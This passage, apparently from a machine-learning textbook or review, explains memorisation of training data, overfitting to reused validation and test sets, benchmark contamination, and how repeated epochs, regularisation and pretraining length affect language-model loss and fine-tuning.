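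Of the usual remedies for overfitting, weight decay lowered the minimum validation loss but had no effect on exposure, and dropout made no significant difference to exposure either. Differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the weights and adds noise, reduced exposure from 31 to about 3 or less. The best model trained this way had a test loss of 1.26, compared with 1.17 for ordinary training.

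Models can also leak real secrets. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees and stopped training at the lowest validation loss. They then extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they looked for.

The risk depends on how often the secret appears and how much other text is in the training data. In a commercial email model trained on a billion word sequences, secrets that appeared once showed no sign of memorisation. Even a secret inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10.

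More recently, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same test to fine-tuning. It describes both asking the model to produce a secret and ranking the secret against alternatives. The ranking is useful because it can detect a slight increase in the secret's probability even when the generated text reveals nothing. Exposure values from different tests aren't directly comparable, because the maximum value depends on the number of candidates.

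In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how long a language model continues to predict text it has trained on better than unseen text. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) without repeating any text, and compared its loss on earlier text with its loss on unseen text. At checkpoints throughout training, the difference was largest for text from about 150 million tokens earlier and mostly disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens. These results are averages over ordinary text in one small model, so the model may still have retained a few unusual passages.

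### Why rare examples may need memorising

Feldman argues that the most accurate classifier often has to memorise some labels. Suppose each class consists of many subpopulations, such as species of bird seen from different angles, and many of these are rare. Many subpopulations will then appear exactly once in the training set. If the network can't predict such an example's label from the rest of the data, it can only get the label right by memorising it.

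Memorising the label is useful if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the distribution, because more examples of it will probably appear. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising gains almost nothing. But one example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a learner that ignores all such examples also loses the useful ones.

Let α be the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that it appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once is

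τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Feldman proved that a classifier's expected error rises by at least τ above the lowest achievable error for each of these single examples it fails to fit. In one case, there are n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses the labels of these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%.

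The argument assumes that rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data, and that a network can't predict their labels from other examples. The second assumption is less plausible for a network that has already learned useful features from a much larger data set. Wrong labels also weaken the argument, because memorising an example's label makes sense only if that label is more likely to be right than any other. If the training set has many similar examples with the correct label, memorising a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm, as it did in the experiments with randomly flipped labels.

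Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on image collections including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Removing memorised examples from the training set significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the network much less accurate on the test image. These pairs are the strongest evidence for the theory because they connect memorising a particular example to success on a particular new one.

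Differentially private training provides less direct evidence. It prevents a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites results where it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. Feldman also cites studies that found larger losses for less common groups. But the noise in private training also makes common patterns harder to learn, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

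*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts those results as support but warns that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of features.

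Memorising a random number in an email doesn't help a model predict anything else, so Feldman's theorem doesn't justify it. The theorem also doesn't rule out correcting memorised labels. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that mislabelled examples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. Deleting every example with a high memorisation score would therefore remove both kinds. It is better to use the scores to decide which labels a person should check first.

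## Reusing the validation and test sets

A network can overfit to examples it never trained on if its developers keep using them to choose between versions of it. Each choice favours versions that happen to do well on those examples, so the chosen version's score on them tends to be too high.

### The best of many scores

Suppose a developer trains 30 models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each one on its own set of 1,000 independent examples. The standard error of each score is 0.95 points. The highest of 30 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about 91.9%. The table shows how far the best score exceeds the true accuracy on average.

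| Models tried | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 30 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

The bias grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

In practice, developers score all their models on the same examples. This makes the bias smaller, because the sampling error that the models share doesn't affect which one wins. Let d be the share of examples that exactly one of two equally accurate models gets right. With 30 models and n examples, the bias is then about

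2.04 × √(d/2n).

Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors have a d of 18%, which gives the 1.9-point bias in the table. Models from the same family make many of the same mistakes, so their d is lower. If d is 4.5%, the bias falls to about 1 point.

Real models also differ in quality, so the winner's lead is usually only partly luck. Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score again has an independent standard error of 0.95. The best of 30 will score about 4.5 points above the average model, and about 0.8 points of that lead will be luck. The developer reports a slightly inflated accuracy but has still found a model much better than average.

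### Choosing the next model from the last score

These calculations assume that the developer settled on all 30 models before seeing any scores. The earlier bound for a finite collection of classifiers applies to a fixed list like this. With 10,000 examples, the bound implies at least a 95% chance that every score is within 1.9 points of its true value for 30 models, or within 3.0 points for a million models.

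But developers usually look at a score, change the model because of it, and score the new version on the same examples. Each new model then depends on the held-out set, so the bound no longer applies. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) began the general study of this problem, which they call adaptive data analysis, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*.

One way to get a valid bound is to count every model the developer might have tried. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* does this with a tree. The first model is at the root, and its score on n examples can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right. Each value might lead the developer to a different second model, and so on, so after k rounds the tree contains at most (n + 1)ᵏ models. The tree doesn't depend on the data, so the earlier bound applies to all its models at once. For 30 adaptive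 rounds on 10,000 examples, the bound guarantees only that the scores are within about 12 points of the truth, compared with 1.9 points for a fixed list of 30 models.

When k models are fixed in advance and scored on n test examples, the largest gap between test score and true accuracy grows like √(log k/n). When each model can depend on earlier scores, the gap can grow like √(k/n). A simple attack achieves this faster growth. In a competition with two possible labels, a participant submits many random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits a final list that gives each example the majority label from the kept lists.

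Suppose the organisers score a participant's 1,000 random lists of guesses on 4,000 hidden labels. About 500 lists will score above 50%, with an average accuracy of roughly 50.6%. A majority vote of those 500 lists will be right about 61% of the time on the hidden labels, but still only half the time on other examples. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, simulated this attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels and 8,000 others. The leaderboard score became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other labels stayed close to 50%.

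An analyst can overfit to a held-out set without cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 input features, none of which were related to the label. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst used the held-out set in only two stages, first to select features and then to score the classifier.

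### Revealing less about the held-out set

A held-out set can be reused more times if each answer reveals less about it. Dwork and colleagues proved that adding random noise to every score helps. If an analyst asks m adaptive questions and gets exact averages, the number of examples needed may grow in proportion to m. With noise, it needs to grow only slightly faster than √m. The proof uses differential privacy, the same idea that limits memorisation during training. When no single example has much influence on the answers, the analyst can't easily tailor a model to the particular examples in the set.

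Their second paper adds a method called Thresholdout, which compares a model's average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set. If the two are close, Thresholdout reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with some noise and uses up part of a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the false discovery in the simulation with meaningless features.

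Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It reports a new score only when a model beats the best reported score by a chosen margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Suppose the margin is one point and five successive models score 90.0%, 90.4%, 89.7%, 91.3% and 91.9% accuracy on the held-out set. The Ladder rounds scores to whole points, so it reports 90, 90, 90, 91 and 91. The developer never learns that the second model did slightly better than the first, so can't build on a difference that may be luck.

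With a margin of η, the best score can improve at most about 1/η times, however many models the developer submits. Most branches of the tree disappear, and the error in the best score is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

For 1,000 adaptive submissions and 10,000 examples, the full tree guarantees only that ordinary scores are within 68 points of the truth, which is useless. With a margin of five points, the Ladder's guarantee is about 16 points. That is still far too loose for everyday use, but it covers every strategy, including deliberate attacks. It applies only to the best score so far, and it weakens if a participant opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) introduced a version with added noise that reduces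 the error to roughly n^(−0.4).

Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates the margin from the data: a new model must beat the old one by more than one standard error of their paired difference. They tested it on 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few changes in the top ten. The rule therefore did little harm to honest participants. A developer working alone can also apply it to a validation set.

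### Little damage on public benchmarks

Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting, because scores on the public leaderboard were often higher than those on the final test. However, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared scores more systematically across more than one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In these competitions, participants had repeatedly scored their models on one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking.

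Research benchmarks have been reused for many more years. To test the effect of this reuse, Recht, Roelofs and two colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2018 and 2019, following the original procedures as closely as they could. According to a summary by Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, but the models ranked in nearly the same order.

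Distribution shift is a more likely explanation for drops this large than overfitting to the old test sets. It means that the new images differed from the old ones in some way that made them harder for every model. If researchers had overfitted to the old test sets, the newest models should have dropped the most, because their designers had seen the most scores. But *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, which Recht co-wrote, points out that models with higher accuracy on the old images also did better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the drop was even smaller for the better models.

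Fregonara and colleagues ran a more direct check. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew new training, validation and test sets from the pool for each run. They chose hyperparameters using only the validation set, and eight architectures averaged 93.9% accuracy on the test set and 86.2% on CIFAR-10.1, one of the replicated test sets. Tuning on the test set can't explain this drop of nearly eight points, because no hyperparameter choice had used the test images. Earlier researchers did develop the architectures on CIFAR-10, but the original test images made up only a sixth of the pool. Here too, the best architecture lost less accuracy than the worst, 6.6 points compared with 8.5.

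The textbook suggests two partial explanations for why so much reuse does so little harm. Researchers' models tend to get the same images right, unlike the random lists in the attack, so choosing the model with the best score selects less for luck. Researchers also tend to publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best, so the field behaves a little like the Ladder. Neither effect protects a small private validation set on which one team compares hundreds of settings.

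### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish an inflated score from a bad choice of model. During a search, the current choice is always the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning occurs if the final choice has a higher true error than an earlier one. Here is an invented search:

| Trial at which the choice changed | Validation error | Test error |
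|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 11.0% |

The final configuration's validation error is 1.5 points below its test error, but the overtuning is only 0.5 points, because stopping after trial 5 would have given a test error of 10.5%. That is 2 points better than the first configuration, so the relative overtuning is 0.5/2, or 0.25. A relative value of 1 means the final configuration is no better than the first, and a higher value means it is worse.

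Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs and found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In about 10%, relative overtuning was above 1, meaning the search ended with a worse model than it started with. These shares cover only runs in which some chosen configuration improved the test score by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 38.5% of runs did not meet this condition. A search with almost nothing to gain can still end with a worse model, so including these runs could change the shares in either direction.

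The average also hides large differences between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15%. A closer analysis of 14,400 searches, each with 500 random configurations for a classification problem with two classes, suggests some reasons:

- With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds of overtuning were about half as high.
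- Repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits of the data, reduced the odds by about 38% compared with a single split.
- The odds were about three times as high for a neural network as for a regularised linear model, and five times as high for CatBoost, a method based on decision trees.
- When overtuning did occur, it was about half as large for searches that used cross-entropy as for those that used accuracy.

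The last result fits the earlier advice to break ties in accuracy with a loss, although cross-entropy made some overtuning slightly more likely. These searches all used small tabular datasets, so the figures may not hold for large image or language models.

Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which setting aside a second validation set for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search. Repeated cross-validation is safer for small data sets, if the developer has the time and computing power for the extra training.

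### Tuning on the test set

Some researchers tune directly on the data they use to report results, without a separate validation set. Benchmark organisers often keep the official test labels secret, so researchers use the public validation set both to choose a model and to report its accuracy. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known image and language models whose published code or papers show this practice.

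To measure the effect of choosing a configuration on the test set instead of the validation set, they trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three small language tasks. For each benchmark, they tested eight architectures in 30 runs each, with a new split of the data and 30 random configurations in every run. The table shows the resulting gain in test accuracy. MNIST-1D is a small artificial version of the digit problem. The language tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The last column is the approximate standard error of a single test score, calculated from the average accuracy and the number of test examples.

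| Benchmark | Test examples | Gain from tuning on the test set | Average gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 points | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 points | 1.28 | 1.34 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 points | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 points | 1.80 | 2.07 |

The average gain is between half a standard error and one standard error on every benchmark, as we would expect if it comes from selecting lucky scores. It is smaller than the two standard errors we would expect with 30 unrelated models, because the models in a run share their test examples and some configurations are clearly better than others. The gain disappeared on CIFAR-10.1, where the configurations tuned on the test set averaged 86.1%, compared with 86.2% for those tuned on the validation set.

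Comparisons between models are fair only if all the models are tuned the same way. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned one architecture on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, that architecture overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. When they tuned all the architectures on the test set, the rankings matched those from validation tuning on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures with nearly equal scores swapped places, and the top architecture stayed the same on all five.

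However, those rankings use averages over 30 runs, and most researchers have only one or a few. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test set reversed an average of between 1 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures. Ordinary variation between runs reversed more, from 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. Tuning on the test set therefore has a modest effect on the ranking, but a ranking from one run is unreliable with either method.

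The experiment also used a mild form of tuning. Random search never uses one score to decide what to try next, and 30 trials is few. One network with 100 trials and larger data sets gave similar results, but Fregonara and colleagues warn that adaptive searches or manual tuning could produce larger gains. They say researchers who tune on the test set should disclose it and compare their models with others tuned the same way, but they don't recommend the practice.

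### Benchmark questions in the training data

Language-model benchmarks have the same selection problem, often with very small test sets. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. If a developer picked the best of 30 unrelated, equally good models, its score would be about 6 points too high. Checkpoints of a single run tend to make similar errors, so the bias would be smaller, but it could still exceed the improvement the developer hopes to find.

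Developers also train language models on huge collections of web text, which may include these benchmarks' questions and answers, a problem called contamination. A model may then answer from memory, even if nobody looked at its benchmark score during development. Suppose a model could solve 70% of the questions without memorising any answers, but it has memorised the answers to a random 20%. It gets all the memorised questions right and 70% of the others, so it scores 76%.

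An ordinary validation curve may not reveal that the training data contains test questions, because a validation set drawn from the same collection of text can contain them too. Searching the training data for the questions helps, but outsiders usually can't do this, and a search for exact matches misses translations and paraphrases.

Researchers can use a parallel test to check for memorised answers without seeing the training data. They write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, keep them private, and score models on both sets with the same instructions. A model that has memorised old answers should do worse on the new questions. GSM1k, for example, is a set of new school mathematics problems modelled on the older benchmark GSM8K.

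As with the new CIFAR-10 images, a drop may only mean that the new questions are harder. A comparison with a model that is unlikely to have seen the old questions, perhaps because its training data predate them, helps to separate the two explanations. In this invented example, each test has 1,000 questions:

| Model | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
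| Reference model | 78% | 76% | 2 points |

Judging by the reference model, the new questions are about 2 points harder, which leaves 6 points that may come from contamination. If we treat the four scores as independent, the standard error of the 6-point figure is 2.7 points, so the evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. A true effect of 2 points would be almost impossible to detect with tests of this size. People can also serve as a reference if the same group answers both sets of questions.

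Even a clear excess drop doesn't prove that the exact questions were in the training data. The developer may have trained the model on thousands of imitation questions, which teach the old benchmark's style without revealing its answers. In either case, the score on the new questions is the better guide for choosing a model. Once the new questions are public, later models may train on them, so the new test is useful only for a limited time.

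### Keeping one test set untouched

The safest approach is to set the test examples aside before training the first model. The developer removes duplicates, splits the data by patient, date or whatever grouping the intended use requires, and stores the test labels where the training program can't read them. The test set should be large enough to support the final claim. At 90% accuracy, 2,000 independent examples give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is too large to confirm an improvement of half a point unless a paired comparison reduces the uncertainty.

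The developer then uses the validation set for every choice, including when to stop training, which checkpoint to keep, which temperature to apply and which seed to deploy. The developer also lists every configuration scored, because the size of the selection effect depends on their number. In a long search, it helps to use the Ladder's rule of replacing the current best model only when a new one beats it by more than one paired standard error. Otherwise, the developer keeps whichever model is simpler or takes less compute to run.

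Before using the test set, the developer writes down the final model, the metric and any planned comparison with another model. The developer then scores that model once and reports the result with its standard error and the number of configurations tried. A test score somewhat below the validation score is normal. If the best of 30 models scored 92% on 1,000 validation examples and then 90.5% on the test set, choosing the model with the best validation score could by itself explain the difference.

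If the developer changes the model after a disappointing test result, the test set has become a validation set, and the next version needs new test examples. A team that expects this can split its test data in half at the start and keep each half unused until it is needed, although the standard error on each half is about 40% larger than on the full set. A developer who fixes a bug in the scoring program can reuse the same test set, provided that the model stays the same and the report mentions the second attempt.

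## Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

A language model learns to predict the next token in its training text. Before 2024, according to Zuo and colleagues, developers trained most large models on their text only once, which leaves almost no generalisation gap. Many now train on their best text repeatedly because high-quality data is scarce. Repetition brings the gap back and can make validation loss rise, but the model may still be improving at the tasks people want it for.

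### Why a single pass leaves no gap

At each step, the training program computes the model's loss on a batch of text and only then updates the weights. Write θₜ for the weights before step t and Bₜ for that step's batch. During a first pass, θₜ doesn't depend on Bₜ. If the program draws its batches at random, then

E[loss of θₜ on Bₜ] = expected loss of θₜ on new text.

The logged training loss is therefore already a held-out estimate, so the validation loss is close to it even if the model has memorised much of what it has read. A clear gap between the two usually has another cause, such as validation text from a different source.

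The equation no longer holds in the second epoch, because by then the weights depend on every batch. Duplicates in the text make it less accurate even in the first epoch.

Developers can measure what a model has retained by scoring old training text again with the finished weights and comparing the result with the model's score on unseen text. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, measured this gap in models with one billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, and found that it shrank steadily as they increased weight decay. The gap also depends on which training text is scored. The small model that Zuo and colleagues studied lost most of its advantage on old text within a few billion tokens, so text from the end of training would show a larger gap than text from the beginning.

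### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They wanted to know how much fresh text would be as useful as a given amount of repeated text. Suppose each repetition is worth a fixed fraction, 1/R*, less than the one before. Adding up the repetitions gives approximately

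D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first epoch, and D′ the equivalent amount of fresh text. The best fit for R* was about 15. For one billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Equivalent fresh tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 billion | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 billion | 0.91 |
| 16 | 10.5 billion | 0.63 |
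| 64 | 15.8 billion | 0.23 |

The total can never exceed 16 billion. Repeating text for the first few epochs, instead of training on new text, raises validation loss very little. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

The formula cannot represent overfitting, because extra epochs can only lower the predicted loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some runs, and suggested that suitable regularisation could prevent this. They left most of those runs out when they fitted the formula.

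In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the rise in loss directly by training eight models on the same billion tokens of web text, with a complete learning-rate schedule for each number of epochs. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters after about 4. But when they increased the amount of unique web text in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs stayed near four at every size.

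In further runs with smaller models, they compared repeated text with an equal amount of fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was roughly

0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

A model trained for four epochs on five unique tokens per parameter has a z of 0.6, and the repetition raises its loss by about 0.012 bits per byte. This fits the earlier finding that repeating data for four epochs barely raises loss. With only two unique tokens per parameter, the increase from four epochs is 0.031 bits per byte.

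For longer runs, Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens lose value sooner than the older 2023 formula predicts. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after 4 to 10 epochs, depending on the number of training tokens per parameter, compared with about 25 epochs under the formula. Their experiments used no weight decay or dropout, which may explain part of the difference.

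Overfitting also depends on the kind of text. A small model trained for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens of code from GitHub finished with its loss 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, but the same model trained on books showed no rise.

### Getting more from scarce text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get when trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together, each larger model did better than the last. The two largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. From four model sizes, they estimated that the loss would approach 3.43 as models grew.

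Ensembles did better still. Averaging the logits of three models, each with 300 million parameters, gave a loss below 3.43. In large ensembles, the best members had trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so a model that looks overfitted alone can be the better choice for an ensemble. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best one, although this compares extrapolated limits rather than finished models. Running many models takes a lot of compute, but a single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

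Another approach is to train a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in a passage, using the text on both sides. An ordinary (autoregressive) language model predicts each token only from those before it. A passage of L tokens has only L beginnings to predict from, but there are 2^L ways to hide its tokens, so a diffusion model trains on a different version of the same text each epoch.

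Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, compared diffusion and autoregressive language models with one billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. They also tested models on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most likely continuation of a text, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. Guessing gives 25% on both. In a longer run with one billion unique tokens and 480 epochs, a diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for the autoregressive model.

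Some of this advantage comes from hiding tokens during training. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) explains that developers can also hide earlier tokens from an autoregressive model while it predicts the next one. When Ni and colleagues hid 10% of the input this way, the autoregressive model's scores improved but stayed well below the diffusion model's. They estimate that diffusion models need more than 100 times as much training computation to reach their full potential. The advantage disappears when text is plentiful. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) cites an estimate that diffusion models may need up to 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models in a single pass through the data.

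Developers can also choose when to repeat a text. Zuo and colleagues propose waiting until the model has begun to forget it. They mixed 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics with different amounts of web text to vary the interval between repeats of each problem. The table shows when accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, first peaked.

| Tokens between repeats | Passes through the mathematics at the peak |
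|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | about 30 |
| 0.95 billion | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | about 175 |

These figures are far above four epochs, but they all come from models with 100 million parameters. Longer intervals also meant a larger share of web text, which could have delayed the peak. Adding 6% web text to training data that was otherwise all mathematics greatly improved accuracy but hardly changed the interval.

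Chai and Xiong provide cleaner evidence that spacing out repeats helps, because they kept the text and the number of repeats fixed. Training on each portion several times in a row, rather than once per epoch, raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

### Benchmark scores that improve after the loss turns up

In the same study, Ni and colleagues followed an autoregressive model with one billion parameters through 64 epochs of training on 1.5 billion unique tokens. At each checkpoint, they computed the model's loss on the right answers to multiple-choice questions and its average loss on the wrong ones. At the first check, a little over one epoch into training, the right answers already had the lower loss. Later the validation loss began to rise, as did the losses on both right and wrong answers. The loss on wrong answers rose faster, so the gap kept widening and benchmark scores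 kept improving.

This invented example shows how that can happen on one question with two options:

| Checkpoint | Loss on right option | Loss on wrong option | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Later | 3.4 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

If these are the losses on the complete answers, the right answer's probability has fallen by a third and the wrong answer's by two thirds, so the right answer has gone from 1.6 times as likely as the wrong one to 3.3 times as likely. Both answers can become less likely because the model spreads its probability over every text it could write. An image classifier's loss can also rise without its accuracy falling, but its probabilities cover only a fixed list of labels.

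The score on a multiple-choice benchmark depends on the margin between the correct and wrong options. Ordinary validation text contains only the continuation that someone wrote, so the validation loss reflects the change from 3.0 to 3.4 but not the larger change in the wrong option.

However, a growing average margin doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Suppose two questions both have a margin of 0.5, and their margins later become 3.0 and −0.6. The average rises to 1.2, but the model now gets the second question wrong. Averaging over the wrong options can also hide a single one that the model rates highly. The benchmark scores are therefore the stronger evidence, and the margins help to explain them.

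The team trained many of its models on one collection of web text and measured validation loss on another, C4, so some of the rise could come from the models specialising in the training collection. But Ni and colleagues saw the same widening margin when the training and validation text came from the same source.

The improvement doesn't last indefinitely. Ni and colleagues point to runs of 192 epochs on 0.5 billion unique tokens, where performance began to decline long after the validation loss had started to rise. Larger autoregressive models also performed worse when text was scarce. With 96 epochs on one billion unique tokens, benchmark scores fell as model size increased from one to eight billion parameters.

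Ni and colleagues found a similar delay in code generation. They trained an autoregressive model with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 epochs on 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python. Its validation loss began to rise early, but its scores on programming benchmarks began to fall only later. The researchers suggest that overconfident predictions of unimportant tokens do little harm to a program.

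Generating text leaves less room for error than choosing between given answers. If a program requires 50 essential choices and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, the whole program is right 61% of the time. At 98% per choice, that falls to 36%. A widening margin on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a model still writes good code.

Lower validation loss often goes with better benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble beat their best model without the extra regularisation by an average of 9% on three benchmarks. They compared recipes after tuning each one for validation loss, whereas Ni and colleagues followed a single run past its minimum validation loss. Validation loss seems more reliable for comparing tuned recipes than for judging a single run after that point.

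Validation loss is also a poor way to compare training datasets. When Ni and colleagues trained models on web text of low, medium and high quality, the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss, but benchmark scores improved with text quality.

### When a better pretrained model is harder to fine-tune

The opposite can also happen, with a pretrained model improving while the model fine-tuned from it gets worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It did no better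 than a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

A training curve can't reveal this problem, because the loss on new text is still falling. Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models that had been pretrained longer lost more of their ability.

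Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe the effect with a standard approximation. Near the end of pretraining, the gradient is small, so moving the weights raises the pretraining loss by about

½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature of the loss in that direction).

Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1. An earlier checkpoint with a loss of 2.60 and a curvature of 10 ends at a loss of 2.65. A later one with a loss of 2.55 and a curvature of 30 ends at 2.70, so it is worse after fine-tuning even though it started with a lower loss.

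The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. On several tasks, longer pretraining still led to a higher loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning, even when they chose the fine-tuning learning rate to suit the new task. A smaller rate could delay this increase, but sometimes worsened performance on that task.

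A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the effect depends on this ratio, the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show it.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that catastrophic overtraining comes mainly from the falling learning rate, not from the number of tokens alone. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the curvature of the loss tends to climb to about 2/η and stay there, so a lower rate allows higher curvature. In two open models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of training, sensitivity to noise was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. Fine-tuning also began to do more damage at that point in one of them, SmolLM3-3B.

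This evidence is suggestive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all finished training with a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile when trained on more tokens.

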